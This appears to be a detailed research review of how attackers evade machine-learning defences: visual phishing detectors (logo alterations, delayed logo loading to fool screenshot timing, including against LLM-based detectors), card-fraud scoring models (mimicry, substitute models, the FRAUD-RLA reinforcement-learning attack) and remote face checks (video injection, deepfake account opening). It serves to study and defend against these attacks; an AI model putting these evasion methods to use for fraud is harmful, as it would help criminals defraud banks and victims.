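| Involution | Logo | 85% | 67% | 4% |
| PhishZoo | Logos within the screenshot | 86% | 86% | 94% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole page | 41% | 41% | 14% |
| EMD | Whole page | 31% | 30% | 26% |

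The seventh detector, DynaPhish, searches the web to identify brands that are not on its list. It was too slow and expensive to run on the full collection. On a sample of 4,190 pages, it detected 22% and, like PhishIntention, flagged no legitimate pages.

PhishZoo's detection rate looks good only because it flags almost everything. PhishIntention avoids false positives by also checking whether a page asks for login details. It therefore misses phishing pages where it finds no such request, which made up 2,155 of the 4,190 sampled pages. An attacker can evade the check by removing the login form, but then needs another way to profit from the visitor.

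Ji and colleagues also reviewed 6,000 failures by hand. They describe three ways attackers get past detectors: exploiting a weakness in the pipeline, such as the login-form check; making a logo or page resemble a harmless one in feature space; and making simple visual changes, such as removing a logo or altering its colours. On one page, the attacker had written Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. Such changes can prevent a match, though a visitor might easily overlook them.

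These findings support the cost argument, and they come from a much larger collection than the commercial detector's 100 pages. But detectors can also miss pages when attackers make no attempt at evasion. Updating Phishpedia's reference list raised its detection rate for listed brands from 74% to 88%, an increase of 42,207 pages. Phishpedia had missed those pages because its logos were out of date, and the attackers may simply have copied the brand's current website.

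The researchers then altered pages imitating 110 brands. They used 13 kinds of visible change found among the failures, another kind generated by a neural network, and several standard methods for calculating subtle changes. Both visible and subtle changes could seriously weaken the logo-based detectors, and subtle changes calculated against one model also worked against others. Detectors that compare whole pages were more stable, but they often named the wrong brand and missed more phishing even without the alterations.

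### When the detector takes its picture

Yuan and colleagues exploited the timing of the detector's screenshot, whereas the attacks above change its content. A detector that waits about two seconds can capture a page before it has finished loading, which takes 7.2 seconds on average according to a measurement they cite. An attacker can delay the logo so that it is missing from the screenshot but appears to visitors at the same address.

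The researchers reviewed 24 papers on visual detectors and found that a few mentioned the risk but none had tested it. Only three said when the screenshot was taken, which was after about two seconds in each case. Other researchers told the team that a security company had run into similar problems in practice.

They tested two kinds of delay. In the first, images appear gradually from top to bottom. In the second, they start coarse and sharpen, as images on slow websites often do. When the screenshot captured no more than a quarter of the logo, the detection rates of PhishIntention and Phishpedia fell from 100% to 0%. PhishLLM, which uses a large language model to identify the brand, still caught about 30%. Coarse logos were less effective, evading PhishIntention up to 62% of the time and Phishpedia up to 50%.

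The drop from 100% to 0% comes from a test on 24 pages, which the researchers chose because PhishIntention detected them in their normal form. They had started with 991 recent phishing pages, of which PhishIntention detected only 125, mainly because the others imitated brands outside its list or were too new. The researchers also chose when to take the screenshots during loading, but a real attacker has to guess when the detector will take them. The attack becomes less effective as more of the logo appears.

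VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, missed nine of the 24 pages before the attack and only seven when the logo was hidden. Without the logo, some pages looked more like a different brand's page, so the detector flagged them for the wrong reason. When the attack delayed the background image as well as the logo, and combined both kinds of delay, half the pages got past the detector.

Attackers can also evade detectors that use language models, since these can only identify a brand from what the screenshot shows. *From ML to LLM* (2024) found that a detector whose model handles both text and images resisted altered pages better than older detectors, but could still be evaded.

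A defender could wait longer before taking the screenshot. That would slow down the automated browsers that search for new phishing pages, and an attacker could respond with a longer delay. But the attacker can't delay the logo indefinitely, because the intended victim is also waiting for the page.

### The visitor as the second check

A phishing page succeeds only if it gets past the detector and then deceives the visitor. If *p* is the chance that the detector lets a page through and *q* is the chance that a visitor who sees it is deceived, the chance of success per visit is

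*P* = *p* × *q*.

In an example with invented numbers, a crude page without a logo might get past the detector 90% of the time and deceive 10% of visitors, for a success rate of 9%. A faithful copy that gets past the detector only 20% of the time but deceives 60% of visitors would have a success rate of 12%. A page that gets past the detector 90% of the time and deceives 60% of visitors would have a success rate of 54%.

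The formula helps to show which changes demand little of an attacker. Rewriting the hidden code, as in the contest, doesn't make the page less credible. Blurring or removing a logo takes almost no work but may make visitors suspicious. The subtle changes used against Chrome take expert work and have little visible effect. An attacker with many potential victims may prefer to lose a little credibility rather than spend weeks programming.

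Draganovic and colleagues tested whether evasive pages deceive people. A security company gave them screenshots of phishing pages from late 2022. Its detector blocks pages with a high score, accepts those with a low score and sends the rest to analysts. The pages in the screenshots had received scores in between, so visitors could see them. Analysts later confirmed that they were phishing.

The researchers showed 18 of these pages and two legitimate ones to 126 people, mostly from German-speaking countries. The survey did not mention phishing. It asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than those who did not.

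IT experts did no better than other participants on the first four pages, but they were more sceptical of the last ten. The researchers had put the most convincing pages first to avoid arousing suspicion, so it's unclear whether the experts became more alert or the later pages were easier to spot.

The high average probably overstates the danger of a typical evasive page. Most of the hundreds of pages from the company were poorly made, but the researchers selected 18 and rated 13 of them hard or moderately hard to recognise. Participants also saw only a screenshot, whereas a real visitor can check the address, which the detector's last step also relies on. But a real visitor may be in a hurry and won't have been asked to judge the page.

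The variation between pages is more useful than the average. The crudest page, a Netflix imitation that looked little like the original, scored about 3, while the best pages deceived almost everyone. Draganovic and colleagues suggest that companies should first fix detector failures on pages that also deceive people, since a visitor who recognises a bad copy can close it.

Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test of delayed loading with 247 people in the United States. In the first part, without being told about phishing, participants compared videos of the same page loading in one second and in two to five seconds. They rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical, and began to notice the difference more clearly at about four seconds. In the second part, the researchers warned participants that phishing pages might manipulate the loading process, but they still said they would trust, or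 somewhat trust, 72% of the delayed pages. The question described each page as belonging to a "well-known website", which may have encouraged participants to trust it.

Longer delays reduced trust, but not by much. When only the logo appeared gradually, the share of trusted pages fell from 78% at two seconds to 71% at five. With both kinds of delay applied to the logo and the background, it fell from 72% to 57%. A detector that waited five seconds would make the attack somewhat less convincing, but most people in the study would still have trusted the page.

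## Card-fraud scoring: learning which payments are approved

Criminals who steal card numbers and banking passwords through phishing still need a bank to approve a payment before they can take any money. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. Fraud is so rare that checking every payment by hand would cost too much, so banks leave most of the screening to machine-learning models.

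A fraudster can learn something about the model from which payments it approves. But the model's input includes records of past payments, which the fraudster can't edit and often can't see. In a 2025 experiment, these records greatly limited one attack against a random forest, but 97% of the attack's payments still got past a neural network.

### Rules, a score and a few investigators

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes how card-fraud detection systems usually work. When someone pays by card, the system receives the amount, the time and details of the card and the terminal (the merchant's card reader or payment page). It also calculates numbers that summarise earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. Handwritten rules and a machine-learning model then examine the payment. A rule might refuse any payment above a certain amount, while the model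 weighs many features at once. A small team of investigators reviews only the most suspicious cases.

An approval isn't always final. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), one of whom works at the payments company Worldline, point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that investigators often analyse suspicious payments before the bank blocks a card. A fraudster whose payment goes through can't tell whether the system classified it as genuine or whether an investigator will block the card later. Banks also update their models as customers' habits change, so a payment pattern that worked last month may no longer work.

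### Features that depend on earlier payments

Raw features describe the payment, such as its amount, card brand and merchant's country. Aggregated features summarise the card's or terminal's history. Carminati, Santini and colleagues used both kinds to study online bank transfers in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Their aggregated features included the number, total amount and average amount of a customer's transfers over periods from an hour to a month, and whether the customer had paid the recipient before.

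An invented example shows why these features are hard to manipulate. Suppose a customer has made *n* payments in the past month, adding up to *S*. If a fraudster adds a payment of *a*, the monthly average becomes

(*S* + *a*) / (*n* + 1).

If a customer has spent €200 in four payments, a fraudulent payment of €300 raises their average payment to €100. An attack in feature space might find that the model would accept a €300 payment with an average of €60, but this is impossible for this customer, because only a €100 payment would bring the average to €60. The same €300 would hardly change the average of someone who spends thousands every month.

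A fraudster can choose a payment's amount and time, and often the merchant, but not the card's brand or history. Small preparatory payments would change some aggregated features, but to plan them the fraudster would need to know the earlier payments and how the bank summarises them. A model may also use features that are entirely out of the fraudster's reach, such as the recent number of frauds at a terminal, which customers and fraudsters generally don't know.

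Carminati and colleagues also tested attacks without this obstacle, by assuming a bank insider who could enter aggregated features directly. Two standard methods of computing adversarial examples then succeeded at least 98% of the time. With both methods, however, the examples transferred to another model only about 16% of the time.

### Differences from attacks on images

Unlike an altered image, a fraudulent payment rarely has to deceive a person, because investigators see only a few payments. The fraudster can also choose any amount the system will accept, and doesn't need to start from an existing payment and alter it slightly.

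The fraudster is worse off in other respects. Someone running a query attack on an image classifier can submit many trial images before the one that matters. Lunghi and colleagues note that a fraudster has no separate trial stage, since every test is a real attempt to pay and the fraudster may lose the use of the card if it is refused. Successful attacks are also harder to reuse than in malware, where a file that evades detection can be used on any number of computers with the same antivirus product, because a payment that works on one card may fail on another with a different history.

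The fraudster therefore has to divide a limited supply of cards between learning and stealing. More experiments may reveal a better pattern, but they use up cards, and the bank may update its model before the fraudster can profit from it. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) point out that a large enough supply would remove much of the difficulty. With unlimited cards, a fraudster could use each one only once while studying the model, so it wouldn't matter if the bank later blocked them.

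### BankSealer: imitating the customer

The earliest attacks used the victim's own payment history instead of experiments. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, attacked BankSealer, which ranks online banking payments by risk so that analysts can check the riskiest first. BankSealer handles transfers, phone top-ups and prepaid card top-ups, but not card purchases.

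BankSealer builds a profile of each customer and gives a new payment an anomaly score for how unusual it is. It then calculates

risk = amount × anomaly score.

A second profile sets limits on the customer's total spending and on the number of payments per day and per month. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies. If a customer spends an average of €1,000 a month with a standard deviation of €400, the monthly limit is €1,400, so a fraudster could take €400 in a typical month without crossing it.

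The researchers treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the amounts and times of a series of payments to steal as much as possible, while keeping the risk of each payment and the customer's totals below the chosen limits. This is a form of mimicry, like the attack on PDFrate that copied the features of harmless files. The researchers assumed that the attacker has malware on the victim's computer, knows how BankSealer works and can reconstruct the customer's profile.

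The data came from a large Italian bank, whose analysts could check roughly 1–5% of payments. The table shows the share of frauds they would have found by checking the payments BankSealer ranked highest. Each range covers two versions of the attack, which aimed for different positions in the ranking.

| Payments checked | Customers with enough history | All customers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19–20% | 5–8% |
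| Top 5% | 100% | 30–43% |
| Top 11% | Not reported | 100% |

For customers with enough history, checking the top 1% had caught 45–98% of simpler frauds, such as transfers with a stolen password. The imitation therefore worked, but only if the analysts checked few payments. Checking the top 5% found every fraud against these customers, but it also raised many false alarms, since only 5–8% of the payments checked were fraudulent.

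These results are for an attacker who submitted only 1% of the planned frauds, about 100 instead of 10,000, which reduced the possible theft by a factor of about 100. When the attacker submitted all of them, checking as many payments as there were frauds caught 85–88% of the frauds against customers with enough history.

The profile with spending limits hardly helped, since the attacker had planned the payments to stay within them. The customers' ordinary payments were real, but the researchers had to invent the frauds because the bank knew of none in its data. At the time, the researchers knew of no banking malware that used such techniques.

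### Training a substitute for the bank's model

Carminati and colleagues later tested a different attack on BankSealer and five other detectors. The attacker trains a substitute model on a collection of bank transactions. Before each theft, the attacker combines a possible payment with the victim's recent history, calculates the aggregated features and submits the payment only if the substitute accepts it. The attacker starts with payments that can exist, so they don't have to turn an ideal list of features back into a payment.

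The attacker needed a month of each victim's history, which malware or a stolen banking password could provide. In the black-box test, the attacker knew nothing about the detector and trained a random forest on older data from the same bank. The researchers tried three plans for each victim: 20 payments of €2,500, ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of payments.

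| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack payments missed | Victims with at least one payment caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. The active learning system combines an anomaly detector with a random forest that learns from analysts' decisions. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

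The attack may have contributed little to BankSealer's alarming figures, because BankSealer had already missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds in the same study. The researchers had kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated payments from foreign countries as suspicious. The random forest's results are much clearer evidence of evasion, because it had missed only 3.8% of ordinary frauds. The frauds in the two tests were not identical, so this comparison is approximate.

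The random forest was also the most consistent detector under attack, although the attacker's substitute was a random forest too. Knowing the detector's features or having its training data made little difference. An attacker with an exact copy of the detector could avoid detection completely by submitting only payments the copy accepted.

Calling the attack "black-box" understates the attacker's access, which includes a bank's old transaction records. The researchers thought these records would be very difficult to obtain, and both of their data sets came from one bank. They also considered the attack risky for a criminal, because the random forest caught at least one payment for more than two-thirds of the victims.

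### FRAUD-RLA: learning from approvals and refusals

In February 2025, Lunghi and colleagues published FRAUD-RLA, an attack that needs neither the victim's history nor a collection of transactions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Here, an action is a payment and the reward is an approval.

The researchers divide a payment's features into three groups and write it as

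*x* = (*c*, *k*, *u*).

The attacker controls the features in *c*, such as the amount. The features in *k* are known but fixed, such as details of the stolen card. Those in *u* are unknown, such as the card's earlier payments. If *f*(*x*) is 1 when the system refuses a payment and 0 when it approves it, the reward is

*r* = 1 − *f*(*c*, *k*, *u*).

In each round, the program receives a new card and sees only *k*. It proposes values for *c*, submits the payment and learns whether the system approved it. After an approval, it becomes more likely to choose similar values for similar cards. It also learns which combinations of values tend to be approved, since a large amount may look normal at a luxury shop and suspicious elsewhere. Its choices vary widely at first and become more consistent as it finds payments that succeed.

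The targets were a random forest and a neural network. The researchers paired each with a rule that refused any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. This prevented the attack from succeeding with values that a real bank would easily reject.

The researchers used three sources of data. The first was a simulator that generated customers, terminals and payments, including frauds that followed set patterns. The second was a widely used collection of real European card payments from September 2013, available on the data-science website Kaggle. The third was a set of artificial classification problems, unrelated to payments, whose difficulty they could vary.

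### Similar detectors, very different results

On the simulated payments, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%, but they behaved very differently under attack. The table shows FRAUD-RLA's average success rate over 4,000 attempts and, for comparison, the best result from imitating genuine payments. Where the table gives a small range, the result varied with whether the attacker knew the features they couldn't control.

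| Features outside the attacker's control | Random forest: FRAUD-RLA | Random forest: imitation | Neural network: FRAUD-RLA | Neural network: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Merchant history | 53% | 57–58% | 91% | 60% |
| Customer history | 73–74% | 66% | 92–93% | 75% |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 97% | 33% |

The last row is closest to the situation of someone with a stolen card. Against the random forest, FRAUD-RLA learned almost nothing useful. Imitation, which picked values at random within a range, succeeded 26% of the time, and FRAUD-RLA's thousands of attempts improved on that by only two percentage points. The random forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds even before any attack.

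The neural network was much easier to evade. When the attacker knew the fixed features, FRAUD-RLA's success rate averaged 79% over the first 300 attempts and 93% over the first 1,000. That implies about 237 approvals in the first 300 attempts and 693 in the next 700, or 99% of those 700, so the attack had found a reliable pattern within a few hundred payments.

The study doesn't establish why the two models differed so much. The random forest may have relied more on customer and merchant history, while in the neural network the amount and other features an attacker can control may have outweighed that history. Testing on ordinary frauds would not have revealed the difference.

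On the Kaggle data, FRAUD-RLA did well against both models. When the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, it averaged 64–69% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network, while the best imitation attack reached 34–35% against the random forest and 26–28% against the neural network. When the attacker controlled at least half the features, FRAUD-RLA averaged 89–91% against the random forest and 93–95% against the neural network.

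The artificial problems show that a random forest can be much harder to evade than a neural network when the categories are clearly separate. On the two easier problems, with three-quarters of the features outside the attacker's control, FRAUD-RLA succeeded at most 7% of the time against the random forest and at least 84% of the time against the neural network. On the hardest problem, even the random forest accepted about 61% of the attempts.

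### How the experiment differs from a bank

The Kaggle results show how the number of features an attacker controls affects the attack, but they are weak evidence of which payments a fraudster could make. The data's publishers had replaced most of the original features with mathematical combinations of them to protect customers' privacy. Outsiders can't tell what each combination means, so the researchers chose at random which features the attacker could control. Changing one combination might mean changing the amount, the cardholder's history and the merchant all at once, and the test doesn't show whether a criminal could do that.

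The researchers also balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent. As they argue, this doesn't directly affect the attack algorithm, FRAUD-RLA, but it does affect the detector. On the simulated data, 95% of the payments that the random forest flagged were frauds. Since it caught 82% of the frauds, it must have flagged about 4.3% of genuine payments. Only 0.17% of the payments in the original Kaggle collection are fraudulent. At that rate, the same random forest would catch about 1,400 frauds in a million payments and wrongly flag about 43,000 genuine ones. A bank would probably need a more lenient threshold, which could let more of the attacker's payments through.

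Other simplifications favour the attacker. The model stays the same for all 4,000 attempts, and the attacker gets an immediate, accurate answer to each. A real bank might update its model, limit how often a card can be used, or approve a payment but block the card later. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUD-RLA doesn't handle delayed answers, frequency limits or categorical features such as merchant type. They don't regard it as an immediate threat to any real system.

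### What a refusal costs

The number of cards an attacker needs depends heavily on the success rate. Suppose that a bank blocks a card at the first refusal and that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, regardless of earlier ones. The chance of getting at least one approval is *p*, the chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. The expected number of approved payments per card is therefore

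*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*).

FRAUD-RLA's average success rate of 28% against the random forest works out to about 0.4 approved payments per card, and its 97% against the neural network to about 32. If a stolen card cost €20, the fraudster would need to gain more than €51 from each approved payment to make a profit against the random forest, but only about 62 cents against the neural network.

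If each refusal loses the attacker a card, 4,000 attempts would use up about 2,880 cards against the random forest and 120 against the neural network. The attacker would lose more than half of those 120 in the first 300 attempts, when the success rate was 79%. Someone with several dozen stolen cards might therefore learn to evade the neural network, but even several thousand would bring little improvement against the random forest.

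Late blocking changes the result most when the model is weak. Let *d* be the chance that an investigator blocks the card after an approved payment. The expected number of approvals then becomes

*p* / (1 − *p*(1 − *d*)).

If *d* is 10%, the figure for the neural network falls from 32 to about eight. The figure for the random forest barely changes, from 0.39 to 0.37, because most cards don't last long enough for an investigator to affect the result.

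These are rough estimates, because attempts on one card are not independent. Each payment adds to the card's history and may make the next look more suspicious, whereas FRAUD-RLA got a new card every round, so the figure of 32 is probably too high. In the earlier substitute-model attack, some victims also seem to have been easier targets than others. Under the plan with the smallest payments, the attacker submitted about 12 payments per victim on average, and 63% of those payments evaded the random forest. If each payment had independently had the same 63% chance of evading it, fewer than 1% of victims would have had no payment caught. The actual share was 7%, although part of the difference may be because the number of payments varied between victims.

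### Recent tests on other fraud models

Many studies still give the attacker control over features that no fraudster could change. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression model on the Kaggle data and reduced its detection rate from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded it, 34 also evaded a random forest trained on the same data.

In the study's example, the attack shifted every feature by 2.2. A fraudster could easily change the time by 2.2 seconds and lower the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. But the attack also shifted all 28 anonymised features, and those changes probably account for most of its effect. The study is therefore good evidence that attacks can transfer between different kinds of fraud model, but weak evidence that someone with a stolen card could carry one out.

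Larger changes did not push the detection rate below 56%. The researchers suggest that very large changes may make payments unrealistic, but that wouldn't explain the plateau. A logistic regression model doesn't check for realism, and its score should keep falling as the features move in the same direction. The model may have given the remaining frauds fraud probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which would leave the attack with no direction in which to change the features. If so, the 56% overstates the model's resistance.

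Zeng and colleagues measured how much realistic limits affect an attack on a neural network. They first ran the attack without limits and counted the altered records that both changed the network's prediction and obeyed the rules of the data. For instance, a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. They then made the attack repair any broken rules as it ran, and finally also restricted it to features that an attacker could plausibly control. The counts are averages over three runs.

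| Data | No limits during the attack | Valid records only | Valid records and controllable features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832.3 |

For online payments, limiting the attacker to controllable features removed over 95% of the valid results, which suggests that the model relied mainly on information the attacker could not change. The restriction affected loans differently because applicants supply much of the important information themselves, including their income and the purpose of the loan. It increased the number of valid results by stopping the attack from altering other fields in ways that broke the rules. The study counts any changed prediction, so some of these results may not have helped a fraudster.

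Testing without limits on the attack can make a model look weaker or safer than it is. The online payment model looks very weak because the attack badly damages its ability to rank frauds above genuine payments. The loan model looks safe if a researcher discards the invalid records, because almost no attack records remain, but an attacker who follows the rules from the start can mislead it thousands of times.

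Zeng and colleagues also found that the choice of test could reverse the ranking of models. On online payments, a neural network withstood one unrestricted black-box attack better than XGBoost, but XGBoost did better after invalid records were removed. The advantage that random forests showed in the two earlier studies therefore may not extend to every model built from decision trees. Among the defences for neural networks, adversarial training worked best on the three data sets in the table, while clipping extreme values gave no reliable benefit.

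None of these experiments sent fraudulent payments to a live bank, and public evidence about what criminals do is limited. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters did not seem to adapt their first payment on a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. That fits the argument about attackers' effort in phishing. If enough crude payments succeed, a criminal has little reason to install malware on a victim's computer or use up dozens of cards training an algorithm.

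## Remote face checks: when another system trusts the identity result

A fraudster who gets a payment approved may still need an account to receive the money, preferably one in someone else's name. Many banks now open accounts without meeting the customer. They ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video, and a remote identity check tests whether both show the same person. Public offices use similar checks, for example when someone registers a company.

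### What the bank receives

An outside supplier often runs the face check for a bank. The customer's phone records the images and a server decides whether the customer passes. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls this arrangement "cross-side" face verification. The supplier then sends the bank the result, perhaps with a score or a reason. The bank's account-opening system acts on that result and may never handle the video.

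A correct pass depends on three things. The face in the selfie must match the face on the document, which a model tests much as phishing detectors compare logos. A live person must be present, so a second classifier looks for signs of a photograph, a mask or a screen. This is called liveness detection, and some versions ask the customer to blink or turn their head. Finally, the video must have come from a real camera during the session, which many systems have assumed without checking.

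The bank may rely on the identity result for years. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, reported that banks often discover AI-generated identity documents only when they re-examine the documents used to open an account. By then, the account may have received stolen money. FinCEN also reminded banks to manage the risk of using outside suppliers at every stage of the relationship.

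### The Shanghai invoice fraud

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a Chinese tax fraud as a "camera hijack attack" on facial recognition. The most detailed account is Lan Tianming's (2021) article in the state-run *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district had charged a group with issuing false value-added-tax invoices for more than 500 million yuan. The group used shell companies that it registered on a government platform, which checked the registrant's face.

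An unnamed suspect told Lan how the group passed the check. They bought strangers' portraits and identity details for 30 yuan (less than US$5) each and animated the portraits so that they nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then supplied the video instead of the camera's picture. The group also used this method on an app for managing electronic business licences, so its members could use the licences as if they were authorised clerks.

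The group was therefore impersonating private individuals, and the systems that relied on the result were the registration platform and the licence app. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, however, appears to place the face check on the tax administration's own platform. In the ATLAS record, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, the attackers open accounts in "the tax system". Lan's version is more specific, and the South China Morning Post was summarising Lan's article. If Lan is right, the error also affected the tax authorities. Once the platform had registered a company, they were dealing with a valid registration and presumably had no reason to ask for the video.

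Prosecutors said in a January 2021 notice that two people surnamed Wu and Zhou had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post. A copy of the ATLAS data in PromptRiskDB's *Consumer Hardware* dates the case to 1 January 2020, which is probably a placeholder for the year. Prosecutors later announced that two people had been sentenced to prison and fined up to 70,000 yuan, according to Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. Yuan Wei (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, a newspaper report on the prosecutors' briefing, adds that they were convicted of infringing citizens' personal information. Neither report names the people convicted, so they may not be Wu and Zhou.

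All these details come from press reports, none of which cites a written judgment. The charges, the invoice total and the outcome came from prosecutors, and the fullest description of the method came from the suspect.

### What the US$77 million measures

The best-known figure in the case, 500 million yuan, is the total of the amounts written on the invoices, including tax, according to Lan. Two sources misleadingly present it as money the pair received. A summary of the ATLAS record by AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says they "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", and Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that they allegedly "netted" US$76.2 million. The dollar amounts differ because they were converted at slightly different exchange rates.

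Buyers pay for false invoices so they can claim expenses that never happened. The seller usually charges a small percentage of the invoice amount. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, the group would have earned about 10 million yuan (US$1.5 million). The reports give neither the group's income nor the tax lost, so the US$77 million figure indicates the scale of the false invoicing, not the amount stolen.

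### In front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, someone shows a real camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, someone inserts false images behind the camera, so the system receives them as if the camera had taken them. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a talk by the editor of the European specification on the subject, divides injection methods into those that make the system accept a false camera as a real one and those that leave the real camera running but replace its images on the way to the next component.

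Carta says that the best liveness detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera. Injecting a video instead lets the attacker avoid the reflections and phone edges that a classifier may be trained to notice. It also preserves all or nearly all of the video's original quality, whereas filming a screen degrades the picture.

The inserted video can also be live. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a second version in which a real camera films the attacker and software replaces the face in real time. The attacker can then follow an instruction to turn left or smile, which a prerecorded video may not do.

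Even a perfect judge of image content would have a blind spot here. Let *v* be a video and *g*(*v*) the classifier's answer, which depends only on what is in the video. Suppose a genuine customer records *v* and passes. A criminal steals the file and inserts it into a new session the next day. The classifier receives the same *v*, so it must give the same answer:

*g*(*v* from the camera) = *g*(*v* from a file).

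More training can't separate the two cases, because any change that rejects the stolen copy also rejects the original. The system needs information from outside the video, such as whether the same file was submitted before, what this customer was told to do, or which device sent the images.

### How far this is evasion

AVID classifies the Shanghai case as an "adversarial example", and the ATLAS record lists evading the AI model as one step. Both descriptions are partly right. The group made videos from still portraits, and the platform's liveness classifier, if it had one, wrongly accepted them as live people. A better classifier might have detected the artificial movement.

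The face-matching model, however, may have correctly decided whether the face in the video belonged to the person on the identity record, which was its task. If the video was a stolen recording of a real customer, the liveness classifier could also be right that it shows a living person. The only mistake would then be the assumption that the person was in front of the camera at that moment. Making either model more robust to altered inputs would not test that assumption.

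Lan's article also describes a clearer example of evasion. RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, computed a pattern from a single photograph of a phone's owner and put it on a pair of glasses. According to the company, someone wearing the glasses unlocked 19 models of phone in 15 minutes. This was a presentation attack that used an adversarial example. The camera was real and the wearer was alive, but the face-matching model got the identity wrong. RealAI's product manager told Lan that adversarial examples were a growing threat, but that most attacks at the time used fakes to get past liveness detection, which fits the evidence from phishing that criminals prefer the cheapest method that works. The suspect in the invoice case charged between 25 and 300 yuan to get someone through a face check.

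### Accounts opened with altered faces

FinCEN based its alert partly on the suspicious activity reports that US banks must file. These reports had increasingly mentioned deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-generated, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert does not include the number of cases, and a bank may be wrong to suspect that an image was AI-generated.

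A Dutch prosecution provides firmer evidence. At ABN AMRO, applicants submit a selfie and a photograph of an identity document. A man used altered images of his own face to pass as other people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the documents came from people who had answered a fake advertisement for a flat. The bank discovered the fraud when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man.

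In June 2026, an Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). By then the count had risen to 47 accounts, some of them used in frauds where criminals pose as bank staff, as Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reports.

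The case shows that altered faces repeatedly got through a large bank's checks. DutchNews.nl does not say whether the man showed the images to a camera or fed them into the system in place of the camera's video, so the case is weak evidence about injection. The application that exposed him also suggests that an obvious mismatch failed to stop the process immediately at least once.

iProov (2026), which sells face checks, describes a different method used in Hong Kong. It says police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards, and that about 30 of the applications succeeded. The group had merged its members' faces into the photographs on the cards. If that account is correct, a member could sit in front of a real camera and pass both the liveness test and the match, because the false image was on the document.

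Injection has also worked in a test environment. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a case, published by MITRE ATLAS in December 2025, in which iProov's own attack team used face-swapping software and a false camera to pass a mobile identity check under another identity. The case does not show how often criminals succeed with this method.

Suppliers publish much more dramatic numbers. Carta's slides cite iProov for a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) repeats Entrust's figure of a 165% rise in deepfake detections in a year. Both suppliers profit from concern about the problem. A 783% increase could be from 100 attacks to 883 or from 100,000 to 883,000. Detections also rise when a supplier gains customers or improves its detector, and they exclude successful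 attacks. The figures are consistent with a growing problem, but they can't show how large it is.

### What the standards test

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, which are made in front of the camera. CEN's European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

Carta describes how a laboratory tests a product under the European specification. The testers look for an injection attack that gets through, then try to reproduce it and rate it. The three levels of testing differ in the number of attacks and the days allowed. The result is therefore more like the outcome of an attempted break-in than a success rate. A pass means that one laboratory found no serious way through within those limits, and Carta notes that no system is invulnerable. Because a product could otherwise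 pass by rejecting everyone, the laboratory also checks that it correctly accepts legitimate users, according to ISS's *SRPS CEN/TS 18099:2025* (2025), the Serbian edition of the specification.

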